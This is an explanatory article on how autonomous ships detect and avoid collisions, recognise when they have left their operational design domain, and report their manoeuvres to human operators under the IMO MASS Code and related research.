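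Published designs assign each nearby ship a state: safe, head-on, giving way, standing on, overtaking or emergency. They differ in how the software enters the emergency state. In *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17*, every change of state passes through "safe", so software that is already giving way to a ship can't enter the emergency state for that ship until it has judged the encounter safe. The paper acknowledges that this is debatable, and a separate short-range layer handles close encounters. Bergman and colleagues let the software enter the emergency state from any other, for example when the other vessel breaks the rules. This seems better, since encounters tend to become emergencies while the software is already dealing with them.

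Here is the whole cycle in simplified form:

```
several times a second:
    tracks = fuse(radar, AIS, cameras)
    wanted = choose_function(tracks, running)   # conditions and priorities

    if wanted is not running:
        start(wanted)                           # act
        running = wanted
        write_to_log(wanted)

        if must_report(wanted):
            notify(operator, wanted)            # notify

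    check_result(tracks)
```

The two lines that deal with notification run after the ship has acted, so deleting them wouldn't change its track. The ship is at level 4 (monitored) on the British scale if `must_report` is always true, and at level 5 (autonomous) if it is always false. To get level 3 (delegated), a programmer would move the notification above `start` and add a pause in which the operator could veto the turn.

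A ship may start a function without notifying its operator because a rule tells it not to, or because no rule covers notification. The second could happen with the collision-avoidance systems that Sitorus et al. and Patil et al. describe, which go from detecting a danger to commanding a manoeuvre without a step for telling an operator. Leaving out that step is natural in research about steering, but a shipbuilder who installed such a system and added nothing would have a level 5 function by default.

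*Navigating the Uncharted Waters* (2025) proposes a backup processor that monitors the main one. If the main processor stops sending data fast enough or gives a dangerous order, the backup takes over and steers the ship to the nearest safe point. Meanwhile, it sends the control station a message about the change of control, but doesn't wait for an answer.

In the last step of the cycle, the software checks the result, mostly by running the same calculation again. If the other vessel also turns, or the northbound ship turns more slowly than expected, the next set of tracks will show it and the software can turn the ship further. Under COLREG, human crews should similarly watch the effect of their action until the other vessel is past and clear.

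### Rules, optimisation and learning

Systems that use this cycle can choose the manoeuvre in very different ways. Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote for each kind of encounter. Optimising software searches for the best course and speed that satisfy a list of constraints. Learned software gets its behaviour from training, either by imitating recorded examples or by trial and error in a simulator.

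The system that Sitorus and colleagues tested follows very simple rules. When a threat appears, it sets the engine to half throttle and turns to starboard by a fixed angle. It responds to only one ship at a time, the one with the highest risk score. When there is no threat, it passes the autopilot's commands through unchanged.

The researchers simulated a ship with this system alongside two others, and trained a second program to steer those two so as to cause a collision. That program could alter each ship's route up to five times, and was rewarded for avoiding abrupt changes so that the traffic stayed fairly realistic. It caused 68 collisions in 100 starting arrangements, and the average collision rate over five separate training runs was 66.8 per cent. Because the other ships were steered to cause collisions, these rates can't be applied to ordinary traffic. But they show how easily an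 opponent, or bad luck, can cause a collision when the system looks at one ship at a time.

Rule-based software can be more refined than this. *Intelligent Sailing Model for Open Sea Navigation* (2025) uses traffic rules to place waypoints around the other vessel. A separate controller then steers the ship along these waypoints, taking its dynamics into account. One stated aim is to let experts and authorities interpret the behaviour, which helps them validate it.

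Patil and colleagues' method uses optimisation to choose a velocity. For each threatening ship, it works out the set of velocities that would lead to a collision and rules them out, with an extra margin for errors in the sensor data. COLREG determines which side of that set the ship may choose from. The software represents shallow water as a group of circles and treats them as stationary obstacles. From the velocities that remain, it picks the one closest to the velocity the ship would otherwise have had. If none remains, it commands the ship to stop.

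The method was tested in simulation on two encounters, one with a ship coming head-on and one that added a ship crossing from starboard. The closest passes were 552 and 597 metres. The calculation ran ten times a second and always took less than 6 milliseconds, so computing power isn't the obstacle. But 552 metres is only 0.3 nautical miles, which would have breached the northbound ship's limit by a wide margin, and two encounters is a very small test. The circles used to represent shoals also covered 23 to 33 per cent more area than the shoals themselves. In a narrow channel, that could rule out the last permitted velocity and stop the ship unnecessarily.

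*JaxNaviSim* (2026) provides a simulator and compares learned methods. In one region, the method that was best at reaching its goal did so 96.7 per cent of the time but had a collision rate of 20.5 per cent. Those figures add up to more than 100, so some runs apparently counted as successes despite a collision. Two other methods reached the goal more often than a basic imitation learner, but their collision rates stayed within 1.4 percentage points of its rate. Adding a component abbreviated PAR to the imitation learner cut its collision rate by more than 90 per cent, to between 1.1 and 3.4 per cent across four regions. That rate would still be far too high for a cargo ship. The results suggest that safety has to be built in separately, because training software to reach its goal does not by itself teach it to avoid collisions.

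In *Sim2Sea*, Cui, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a learned method for choosing a ship's heading. Their software chooses among 18 headings spaced evenly around the compass, after a geometric check removes the unsafe ones. They trained it entirely in simulation, varying the conditions so that it wouldn't depend on any one set of them, then ran it without further training on a 17-ton unmanned vessel in congested waters. They believe this was the first success of its kind on a vessel of that size. A loaded cargo ship weighs hundreds of times as much and responds far more slowly, so the result may not apply to one.

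These tests can't be used to rank the three approaches, because one was tested against opponents that were trying to cause collisions, another in two set encounters, and the learned methods in a different kind of traffic. The approaches differ more clearly in what an investigator could find out afterwards. A log from a rule-based system can show that d fell to 0.71 and that the limit was 1. Patil and colleagues list the limited transparency of learned software among the obstacles to using it where safety is critical. This counts in favour of written rules on a ship that notifies nobody, because the log may be the only record of why it turned. However, Cui and colleagues point out that rule-based methods become ambiguous when several vessels meet, and can be indecisive or too cautious.

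Researchers are also combining the approaches. Cui and colleagues' geometric check is a written rule that checks a learned choice. *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea* goes further and uses a state machine to determine which actions comply with the traffic rules in the current situation, so that the software can verify that a learned choice is one of them.

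### Where the cycle breaks down

If the sensors miss a vessel, no later step in the cycle can make up for it. *Near-Shore Mapping for Detection and Tracking of Vessels* (2025) describes how this might happen to an autonomous ferry. To avoid tracking every quay and rock, the software uses a map of fixed objects and ignores echoes from them. A vessel that was docked during mapping becomes a fixed object on the map. If it later moves into the ferry's path, the ferry doesn't detect it until it is well clear of its old position. The paper's remedy is to map only objects that can't move.

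Reporting every manoeuvre wouldn't help when the software has no track, because it then starts no function to report. An operator would receive no report from either a level 4 or a level 5 ship.

False tracks may make the ship turn to avoid something that isn't there. Radar echoes from waves can look like a vessel, and if the software fails to match a ship's AIS entry with its radar entry, it counts one ship as two. In a system that handles one threat at a time, a false track with a high risk score could also rank above a real ship.

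Even a correct track can jump when AIS or radar drops out. Many systems simply switch to the remaining sensor, and Liu and colleagues warn that this can cause sudden changes in a ship's estimated position, speed and course. Their system blends the old estimate into the new one, giving the old estimate less weight as it ages.

A small jump in an estimate can change the software's decision near a threshold. If the estimate of the other vessel's course moved by 6 degrees, from due west to slightly north of west, the northbound ship's predicted distance would rise from 0.71 to 1.04 miles. With a single limit of 1 mile, the software would cancel the avoidance turn, then start it again when the estimate moved back. With the table's exit limit of 1.3 miles, only an error of about 11 degrees or more would cancel the turn. A wider gap between the limits would protect better against such errors, but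 would keep the ship off its route for longer after the danger had gone.

If the ship reported each switch, the operator would get a burst of messages and know at once that something was wrong. Without these reports, the only outward sign would be an unsteady course, which ships should avoid under Rule 8 because other vessels can't interpret it.

Two functions can also require different maneuvers. Suppose a shoal lies east of the northbound ship. Collision avoidance calls for a turn to starboard, grounding avoidance forbids it, and route following keeps commanding a return to the planned line. IMO expects a navigation system to coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting commands, but leaves the method to the designer.

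One solution is to give the rudder a single source of commands. In the simulated ship of Sitorus and colleagues, the autopilot's orders all go through the collision-avoidance system, which passes them on or replaces them, so the rudder can't receive conflicting orders from the two systems. The order it receives may still be a bad one, because a turn away from one ship can lead straight towards another or onto a shoal.

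Patil and colleagues avoid this by putting ships and shallow water into the same calculation, so that any velocity the system selects is acceptable for both. But there may be no such velocity, and then the ship has to stop. A large ship can't stop quickly, and a stationary ship in a traffic lane is itself a hazard.

The backup processor in *Navigating the Uncharted Waters* settles conflicts more bluntly, by cutting the main processor's power. But the backup runs simpler software than the main processor. If the main processor orders an unusual turn in response to something the backup can't recognise, the backup may classify the turn as a fault and disconnect the main processor even though the turn was correct.

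## How the ship recognises the limits of its own competence

At level 5 of the British scale, on-board systems may start functions without notifying anyone, but only "within the context of the system capabilities and limitations". The ship therefore needs a way to detect when it has reached a limitation. Before the software starts a turn on its own, a separate check has to establish that the radar works, that the weather is within limits and that the ship is in waters its designers prepared it for. The software that calculates the closest approach does the same arithmetic with good tracks and bad ones, and would order the same turn even if the sea were too rough for that turn.

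### Limits inside limits

IMO wants designers to use a risk assessment to set an operational design domain (ODD) for each autonomous function. The domain covers conditions outside the ship, such as wind speed and wave height, and conditions inside it, such as a failed component. A broken gyrocompass can therefore put a function outside its domain even in calm, clear weather.

The whole ship's operational envelope (OE) should allow for every reasonably foreseeable degraded state, such as one in which fog has blocked the cameras and a remote operator steers by radar. The Code isn't entirely consistent about degraded states. It defines normal operation as anything within the envelope, which includes degraded states, but also defines a degraded state as a deviation in normal operation. Its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that carries on at reduced performance after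 a failure, which sounds more like a degraded state. Designers and flag states will have to agree which term applies to which condition, and the ship's alerts depend partly on what they decide.

The designers have to work out when the ship enters each fallback state, what it does there and how it recovers. A fallback state may result from navigation trouble, a lost connection, a security breach at the control centre or a fire in a compartment linked to the ship's controls. A fire confined to any other compartment should not cause one.

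The record attached to the ship's safety certificate has one table for fallback states and another for contingency plans. Each table lists the triggering conditions and the planned responses. If there are several fallback states, the record should also give their order.

### A radar fails in fog

The northbound ship illustrates how these stages follow one another, using invented limits. It has one radar, several cameras and an AIS receiver. Visibility is 4 miles and falling. When visibility is below 5 miles, the design documents allow autonomous collision avoidance only if the radar works. The radar is working, so the function is inside its domain.

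Then the radar fails. The cameras still cover 4 miles and AIS still shows the vessels that transmit, but collision avoidance is now outside its domain. The designers foresaw this, and the envelope lets the ship continue at 6 knots, in visibility of at least 2 miles, if a remote operator takes over collision avoidance. Once the ship has slowed down and the operator has taken over, using the camera pictures, the ship is in a degraded state.

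The fog thickens until visibility is below 2 miles. A vessel that isn't transmitting could come close before the operator saw it. The envelope doesn't cover this, so the ship enters its first fallback state, in which it stops, holds position with its thrusters and sounds fog signals. If the fog lifts or the radar restarts, the ship can return to its envelope and resume the voyage.

Suppose instead that the current is too strong for the thrusters and the ship drifts towards a shoal. It drops anchor, which is its second fallback state. IMO wants anchoring gear that software or a remote operator can activate in such cases. If the anchor drags, the contingency plan takes effect, and the master might call for a tug and warn nearby ships by radio.

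In clear weather, the same radar failure would not have taken collision avoidance out of its domain. On a ship with two radars, the outcome might also depend on which one failed. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* compares the two common types. S-band radar, which uses a longer wavelength, detects vessels reliably in bad weather but is worse at picking out small ones. X-band radar gives a sharper picture, but rain and snow weaken its signal. A ship that lost its S-band radar in heavy rain would therefore have to rely on X-band, which rain affects more.

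IMO also defines an unsafe state, in which a system is outside its envelope but not in a fallback state. The northbound ship would be in this state for some minutes while it slowed to a stop, and could be in it for much longer if nothing aboard detected that it had left its envelope.

### Dividing the work between people and software

In the fog, the operational envelope specified both the conditions and who would do the work. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) argues for including this division of tasks. It starts from the operational design domain (ODD) used for cars, which doesn't cover what people are responsible for.

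*Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) describes the operational design domain for cars. It covers fixed features such as road type and permanent signs, changing ones such as weather and light, and moving ones such as pedestrians. An automated driving system should engage only within this domain, and should promptly begin a fallback manoeuvre if it leaves it.

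Rødseth and colleagues give several reasons why ships need more than this. Carmakers are trying to remove the driver, while the shipping industry mostly expects people and software to share control. A large ship costs enough, and can do enough damage, to justify paying people ashore to supervise it. Ships are also slow and usually have room to manoeuvre, so an operator has some time to understand the situation. Software can model weather and coastlines, but it can't predict with certainty what a person steering another ship will do.

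In one scheme, designers divide the ship's operational envelope into regions for each function and assign each region to software, people or both. The regions must cover the whole envelope, because a gap would leave nobody in charge of the function under some conditions. They also must not overlap, because it would then be unclear who was in charge.

Rødseth and colleagues then compare two times. The response deadline, T<sub>DL</sub>, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe without help. The maximum response time, T<sub>MR</sub>, is the longest an operator could need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The arrangement is safe only if:

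T<sub>DL</sub> > T<sub>MR</sub>

When the northbound ship's radar fails, the ship is doing 12 knots and its cameras cover 4 miles. If a vessel that isn't transmitting approaches head-on at 12 knots, the gap closes at 24 knots and the two meet 10 minutes after it comes into view. A person has less than 10 minutes to take over, because the ship also needs time to turn. As a rough guide, Rødseth and colleagues allow about 1 minute for someone who is awake but doing another task and 20 minutes for someone asleep, so only the person who is awake could take over in time.

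Each function has its own deadline for a person to step in, and the shortest one applies to the whole ship. If collision avoidance needs a person within 10 minutes, so does the ship, even if its engine can run unattended all night.

Some automation can control a ship for a while but can't calculate for how long, so the operator has to judge when it is safe to look away. Other automation can calculate this limit and alert the operator in time. A ship that sends no routine messages needs the second kind, because its operator has little other information.

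The paper gives the example of a system that would prompt the operator to take over if traffic became too dense, and would keep control while it waited. If the operator didn't respond by a deadline, the ship would stop and hold position.

Rødseth and colleagues also wanted an envelope that didn't depend on a particular place. Five of the six sets of guidelines they examined tied approval to a geographic area, which makes it costly to move a ship. The researchers broke a return voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway into 20 operations, then reduced these to six general types. An owner could then move the ship by showing that conditions on the new route fell within those already approved. IMO's envelope includes the geographic area of operations as well as the division of tasks, so a ship that moves to another coast will probably need a revised envelope.

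### Why no fallback is safe everywhere

Rødseth and colleagues call their equivalent of a fallback state a "minimum risk condition", because a fully safe condition may not exist. They give the example of a ship at sea with a stopped engine.

| Action | Where it may work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Open water with little traffic | The ship drifts, blocks other vessels or takes too long to stop |
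| Hold position | Sheltered water, with engines and positioning working | Wind or current is too strong, or power fails |
| Anchor | Shallow water with a suitable seabed | The water is too deep, the anchor drags or it hits a cable |
| Continue slowly | A channel with safer water ahead | The ship may move towards something it hasn't detected |

Stopping, holding position, anchoring and continuing slowly all have drawbacks in a busy channel. Suppose a crewless ship loses its radar in fog while in a narrow channel. If it stops or holds position, a ship following a mile behind at 12 knots will reach it in five minutes, and may need longer than that to stop. Under COLREG, ships must avoid anchoring in a narrow channel if they can. If the ship continues slowly, it will eventually clear the channel, but it can no longer reliably detect what is ahead.

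The designers could deal with this by tightening the envelope, for example by letting the ship enter the channel only with two working radars and an operator ready to take over. The ship would then need a fallback state less often, but it would spend more time waiting outside the channel.

Depending on the risk assessment, IMO may expect a ship to have more than one independent fallback state available at any time. Holding position and continuing slowly may both need the same engine, so a single failure could rule out both. Anchoring doesn't need propulsion, so it is a useful second choice where the water is shallow enough.

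*Foundation models on the bridge* compared fixed responses with AI models' choices in 40 harbour scenes, each with an unusual hazard such as a fire, a diver's flag or a person in the water. At least 11 people judged the possible short manoeuvres in each scene. Holding position was acceptable in 45 per cent of the scenes, and steering to starboard in 50 per cent. The best AI model, choosing from the same manoeuvres, made an acceptable choice in 68 per cent, with a typical delay of 16 seconds.

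That is an improvement, but with 40 scenes the margins of error overlap, and nearly a third of the best model's choices were still unacceptable. The models could choose only straight paths in front of a single camera, so the best manoeuvre may not always have been an option. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

In a simulation of the 10 fire scenes, keeping the same course brought the vessel 4.3 metres closer to the fire on average after a minute, while the model's choices took it 3.5 metres further away. Holding position left the distance unchanged, so a vessel that always stopped would have stayed near the fire.

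### Limits that instruments can measure

A ship can enter a fallback state only if something detects that the ship has left its envelope. IMO also says that each autonomous system on board should be able to detect whether its current state of operation meets its ODD. The provision doesn't specify how the system should do this or how often it may be wrong.

A ship can detect fairly easily when it has reached some of its limits. Instruments can measure wind, roll, water depth and position, and software can compare each reading with a set limit. IMO's framework for describing a ship's operations suggests limits of this sort, including "no more than 'X' ships within six nautical miles", where the designer has to supply the X.

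The German B ZERO project set out to supply such numbers. It was developing a system that could keep watch alone for eight hours on a crewed ship. *Learning to Swim* (Ugé and Hochgeschurz, 2021) lists 15 factors that limit the system's ODD. Six project partners, four of them with nautical experience, helped refine the list through a questionnaire.

The response depends on which limit the ship reaches. An officer must take over the watch in winds of Beaufort force 8 (a gale) or more, or if the radar or another essential system fails. An officer comes to the bridge, assesses the situation and may leave the system in control if visibility drops to 3 miles or less, or if the radar loses a vessel within 12 miles and there is no AIS data for it.

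An officer also has to assess the situation if the ship must give way to another vessel that will pass within 1.5 miles in 12 minutes or less. In the previous section's example, the northbound ship resumed its heading once it could pass 1.3 miles clear. Under B ZERO's limits, an officer would have been called to the bridge about two minutes later, although the software was handling the encounter as designed.

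Ugé and Hochgeschurz also grade the conditions in which a system may work. A higher grade means the system can handle harder conditions and is therefore more autonomous. The table shows some of the grades.

| Grade | Visibility (nautical miles) | Wind (Beaufort) | Wave height (metres) | Ships within 12 nautical miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 or more | Below 2 | Below 2 | Fewer than 5 |
| 2 | 12–15 | 2–4 | 2–4 | 20 |
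| 3 | 8–12 | 4–6 | 4–6 | 55 |
| 4 | 6–8 | 6–8 | 6–8 | 115 |
| 5 | 2–6 | 8–10 | 8–10 | 200 or more |
| 6 | 0–2 | 10 or more | 10 or more | No such grade |

They grade wave direction, time of day, closest approach and time to closest approach in the same way. They also grade the ship's motion, speed, clearance under the keel, distance from the planned track and phase of voyage. The grades for phase of voyage run from specially declared areas, through open-sea passages and fairways, to pilotage and berthing.

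To combine the grades, Ugé and Hochgeschurz plot them on the axes of a spider chart, join the points and calculate the area inside. A larger area means more autonomy. They acknowledge that a system with moderate grades throughout can have the same area as one with a mix of high and low grades.

The area also depends on the order of the axes. Suppose a system has grade 6 on two of five axes and grade 1 on the other three. Its area is twice as large when the two high grades are on adjacent axes as when they are apart. The individual grades are useful for comparing systems, but the combined score is a poor guide to what a ship can do.

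Even these limits are hard to apply. Ugé and Hochgeschurz had not yet defined "heavy traffic", which requires an officer to take over, and they were unsure how the system would measure visibility. A camera image with no ships in it could show an empty sea or fog, and a traffic count includes only the vessels the ship has detected.

The project left people to decide about conditions the system couldn't easily assess. While planning the voyage, they would mark shallow water, dangerous areas, vessel traffic service areas and areas of expected bad weather as unsuitable for autonomous operation. The system would hand over the watch before the ship entered any of these areas. This is sensible for hazards shown on a chart or in a forecast, but it doesn't help with a radar that gradually stops detecting small boats.

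### How reliable is the ship's own perception?

For cars, Ünal and colleagues tested whether general AI models could recognise ODD conditions in photographs without special training, partly because building a separate detector for each condition would take enormous effort. Their 232 categories included weather and reduced legibility of signs. A similar model might detect that a ship is in fog, but it wouldn't measure how many vessels the ship's detectors were missing as a result.

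Many detectors attach a confidence score to each object they report. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, 90 per cent of the objects reported with 90 per cent confidence are real. The ship could then treat low scores as a sign that it is approaching the limits of its competence.

A detector gives no confidence score to a vessel it misses. Suppose that 100 vessels pass in fog and the detector reports 60 objects, each with 90 per cent confidence. If 54 of those objects are real vessels, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, yet it has missed 46 vessels.

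Research on cars suggests this is a practical problem. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two earlier studies of detectors working in conditions unlike those in their training data. In one, the detector's errors were mostly missed objects. In the other, recalibration improved the confidence scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately there. Neither method could guarantee a maximum rate of misses in the new conditions.

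More elaborate estimates of uncertainty have a similar weakness. One approach trains several copies of a model and treats disagreement between them as a warning. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites research by Ovadia and colleagues, who found that this and other popular methods became much worse calibrated when the data changed. They may therefore be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, when a ship especially needs them.

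Low uncertainty isn't good evidence of competence. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (2026) compared four AI models for robots that collect rubbish under water. The best performers tended to be relatively uncertain, so a shipbuilder who chose the most confident model could end up with a worse one.

Another approach is to check the tracks instead of the individual detections. The software predicts where each vessel will be and how large the error is likely to be. If the next measurements keep falling well outside that margin, the software has underestimated the error. *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method that turns this comparison into a "trust factor" for each nearby ship and uses it in training the collision-avoidance software. The comparison can expose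 a poor track, but only for vessels the software is already tracking. According to *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility*, combining sensors in a way that accounts for their uncertainty is still an open challenge.

Software can also look for inputs or behaviour unlike anything in its training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels* (Isaku, Sartaj and Ali, 2025) applies this to a vessel's own movements. One model learns how the vessel normally moves and predicts its next 60 states, one second apart. A second model, also trained only on normal data, reconstructs those predicted states. If the reconstruction is poor, the system treats the predicted states as abnormal.

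The researchers simulated five vessels, including two underwater vehicles, and added faulty sensor readings, rudder errors and sudden currents. The system's best scores for separating normal from abnormal states reached 99 per cent. A minute's warning could be valuable, since Rødseth and colleagues allow about that long for an operator who is awake but busy.

Those scores may not carry over to real ships, whose behaviour and surroundings vary more than a simulator's. Even a 1 per cent false alarm rate would produce 36 false alarms an hour if the system checked the ship once a second. Designers could require several abnormal results in a row before raising an alarm, but the warnings would then come later. Because this system monitors how the vessel moves, it also wouldn't detect that a camera had missed another ship.

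The system in *Foundation models on the bridge* looks for unfamiliar scenes. A fast check compares the camera image with previous experience, and an unusual result triggers a slower AI model that interprets the scene. The researchers tested the fast check only on a small scale. In their five runs on the water, a person raised the alert by hand, so the runs tested how the vessel responded to an alert but not whether it could recognise the need for one.

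The slower models also had trouble with small objects. Across all the models, 64 per cent of the answers about diver's flags and 30 per cent of those about people in the water fell into the worst-scoring quarter, compared with about 1 per cent of those about fires. Some of the poor answers recommended a sensible action, such as slowing down or keeping clear, without identifying the hazard, so an operator who read only the recommendation might think that the model had interpreted the scene correctly.

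### When the ship misjudges its limits

The radar in the fog example failed outright, which is easy to detect. Suppose instead that it slowly loses sensitivity. It still shows large ships but stops showing small boats. The radar reports no fault, and the software that checks the ODD finds visibility, wind and traffic within their limits. Conditions even appear easier, because the traffic count has fallen as the radar misses boats.

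The ship is now outside its design domain and perhaps its envelope, but nothing aboard has detected this, so it doesn't slow down, call the operator or enter a fallback state. This is the main weakness of relying on a ship to recognise its own limits. Requiring a message on entry to a fallback state doesn't solve the problem, because a ship that hasn't detected that it is outside its limits won't enter that state and so won't send the message.

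Stricter limits would help only with quantities that the ship measures correctly. If designers made the ship stop whenever its perception was slightly doubtful, it would stop often, sometimes where stopping is dangerous. Operators might also learn to ignore its alerts.

A better protection is to check the radar against an independent source. The software could count how many of the vessels transmitting on AIS also appear on radar. If the radar normally shows nearly all of those within 6 miles but now shows only 7 out of 10, it has probably deteriorated, even if it reports no fault. This check wouldn't work in empty waters, and it might miss a fault that affected only the detection of small boats, because they often don't transmit.

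In one part of the Code, IMO asks for an independent check on the system that continuously monitors the ship's stability. An independent function or a human operator should be able to supervise that system and detect failures or degraded performance. The chapter on navigation has no equivalent. More general provisions call for redundancy and human oversight, but a flag state that wants an independent check on how well a ship detects other vessels will have to ask for it.

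## When the ship should tell people, and when it cannot

A ship can't report a problem that nothing aboard has detected. Designers must decide in advance whether the software sends a message when it detects a problem or starts a function on its own, who receives the message and how urgent it is. The International Maritime Organization (IMO) gives them guidance for some events but not others, and every message depends on a working communications link.

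### What the MASS Code expects a ship to report

For some events, the IMO wants a person to approve the ship's actions beforehand. For others, it wants an alert. Some information only has to be available to anyone who looks for it.

| Event or information | What IMO expects | Form |
|---|---|---|
| The ship receives or changes a voyage plan | The master checks and approves it | Approval beforehand |
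| Circumstances force the ship off its plan | The navigation system alerts the master | Alert |
| The ship enters a fallback state | The ship is capable of notifying remote operators and any crew | Alert, but only as a capability |
| A critical system leaves its design domain, or is about to | Designers consider an alert | Alert, given as an example |
| Fire breaks out | Operators and any crew learn where it is and what the fire-protection systems have done | Alert |
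| The surroundings, and the system's analysis of them | The system makes them accessible "as necessary" | Available on request |
| Progress along the route | The system makes it available "as necessary" | Available on request |

The navigation system may draw up a voyage plan itself, but it must present the plan in a form the master can approve. The master doesn't have to answer an alert about a departure from the plan. The Code doesn't define when a departure becomes a change of plan, so a long detour around a fishing fleet could need either an alert or approval.

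In the earlier example, the northbound ship's avoidance turn took it about two-thirds of a mile east of its planned line. The turn needs no alert if the preset limit is a mile. If the limit is half a mile, it does need one, but it is unclear whether the software should alert the master when it orders the turn or five minutes later, when the ship crosses the limit.

The fallback provision calls only for the ability to send the message, so a builder could satisfy it with equipment that can do so, even if the owner then switched the message off. The chapter on alerts partly closes this loophole. Its examples of alerts to consider include entering a fallback state, recognising the need to enter one, and being unable to enter one. Remote operators should also be able to know when conditions have gone outside the operational envelope. An owner would therefore have trouble persuading a flag state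 to accept a silent fallback. There is also a practical reason to call only for a capability, because the message cannot arrive if the ship enters a fallback state after its link has failed.

IMO is most explicit about fire. Operators should learn where the fire is and what the fire-protection systems have done, such as releasing extinguishing gas. If nobody acknowledges the alarm, a second one should go off at the control stations and throughout the ship. IMO doesn't ask for a similar report when the ship automatically turns to avoid a collision.

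The system that monitors stability should raise an alert when the ship's motions exceed set limits, and should be able to suggest a new course or speed to a person. By contrast, software that detects a dangerous vessel can turn the ship without first proposing the turn to anyone.

The master should receive alerts and have access to the alert system at all times. Only the operator in charge of a task should have to acknowledge its alerts, though other screens may show them. In a centre that runs several ships, operators should be able to sort alerts by ship and pass one ship's alerts to a colleague.

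### Do other clauses cover an avoidance turn?

The collision-avoidance provisions contain no express duty to report a manoeuvre, but other parts of the Code might supply one.

The chapter on alerts mentions "dangerous target alarms", which should appear at the control station for collision avoidance and be acknowledged there. Such an alarm would at least alert the operator to the other vessel, but the example only shows where an alarm should appear, not when one is required. If designers set the alarm to go off at half a mile and the turn to start at one mile, the ship could turn in time without ever setting off the alarm.

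Under the provisions on human oversight, operators should be able to supervise the system and "verify system-initiated decisions, as appropriate". Operators can't verify a decision they don't know about, so this seems to favour reporting such decisions to them. However, "as appropriate" allows operators to check some decisions afterwards, or not at all.

IMO's software chapter comes closest to requiring the ship to notify its operators. IMO wants operators to be able to check the system's behaviour "at any time during operations", with timely indicators of what it is doing. A line on the operator's screen that changed from "following route" to "avoiding vessel" would probably meet this, but it wouldn't attract the attention of an operator who was busy with another ship.

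Together, these clauses probably mean that an operator should be able to find out about a turn while it is happening, but that no alert has to interrupt the operator. A ship that showed its turns only on a status display would comply. Level 5 of the British scale allows a ship to send nothing at all, which would be hard to reconcile with the Code while the ship's link was working.

### The case for silence

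The main argument against more notifications is that too many messages make operators miss the important ones. IMO accepts this and says that, where practicable, there should be no more than one alert for each situation that needs attention, and that the alert system should be able to limit the total number of alerts, especially high-priority ones. The SEAMLESS project's pared-down screens are based on the same reasoning.

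Suppose an operator looks after four ships, each of which makes three avoidance turns an hour and sends a message at the start and end of each turn. The operator would get 24 messages an hour, or one every two and a half minutes. With ten ships, it would be one a minute. Almost none of the messages would require action, and the operator would soon learn to dismiss them.

Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch considers people poor monitors. In its annual report of July 2025, described in Marine Link's *Tech Talk* (2026), the branch warned that under-stimulated people find other things to do and can be reluctant to use functions that would alert them to trouble. This is a good reason not to rely on an operator to notice a turn on a screen, but it doesn't clearly justify withholding notifications, because an operator who receives none for hours is under-stimulated too.

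Limited bandwidth is also a reason to hold back pictures, but rarely a reason to hold back a short message, except on very slow links such as the acoustic ones used under water. In April 2025 the US Navy tested crewless boats and flying drones together in California, using Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. The Navy's safety report, quoted in Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), found that Starlink struggled with the data needed to control several vehicles at once. But a text message about a turn may take only a few hundred bytes, while video can take millions of bits every second.

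Navies have another reason to keep a ship silent, because a radio transmission can reveal its position. The European Defence Agency's guide allows for planned silence, which it calls deliberate autonomy. The risk of revealing a position matters little for cargo ships, which already broadcast theirs.

Finally, the ship may not have time to wait for its operators. The European Defence Agency points out that communication between a vessel and a distant control station takes time, and that a response has to come before events escalate beyond what the system can handle. This justifies acting without permission but not withholding a message, since the ship can send one while it turns.

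For merchant ships, the strongest of these arguments is the one about overload. But it applies to notifications that interrupt a person, and a ship can send data to a screen ashore without sounding an alert.

### The case for reporting

Ocean Infinity, which runs ships with small crews or none, says that "uncrewed doesn't mean unattended". Marine Link's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn't Mean Operating Without People* describes its approach. In the company's coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, one control centre can oversee several vessels at once, with operators who monitor them and step in when required. The company has a commercial interest in control centres. Its account doesn't settle whether operators need a message about every turn, but they can hardly step in if they don't know what the ship is doing.

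Reports can also expose faults. Suppose a ship usually makes three avoidance turns an hour in a busy lane and has made none since morning. The traffic may be light, or the radar may have stopped detecting small boats, like the slowly failing one in the previous section. The missing reports wouldn't prove a fault, but they would give an operator reason to check. If the ship never reported its turns, the operator would not have this clue.

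In the European Defence Agency's guide, a vessel at the operated or directed level usually responds to an abnormal situation by informing the control station, where a person assesses the problem and acts. From the delegated level upwards, the vessel should identify faults, decide and act by itself. The guide calls for an alarm and reporting system at every level that covers important sensors, lights and machinery, so a vessel that turns without notifying its operators should still report a broken radar.

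The remaining argument is about trust. Nigel Lee of Robosys Automation, which makes autonomous navigation software, stresses the need to build trust among seafarers, ship managers, flag states and insurers, according to Marine Link's *Tech Talk*. Reports would let these people compare the software's choices with what a good navigator would have done, particularly if each report gave the reason for the choice. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) is about contrastive explanations, which explain why the software chose one action over another. For the northbound ship, the explanation might be that a 6-degree turn would also have kept the other vessel a mile away, but the other vessel's crew might not have noticed so small a turn.

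### Designs between silence and constant reporting

**Reporting by exception** means the ship alerts the operator only when something unusual happens, as in SEAMLESS. This greatly reduces the number of messages, but the operator is overloaded again if the limits that trigger an alert are too strict, and the first alert may come with little time left to respond if they are too loose.

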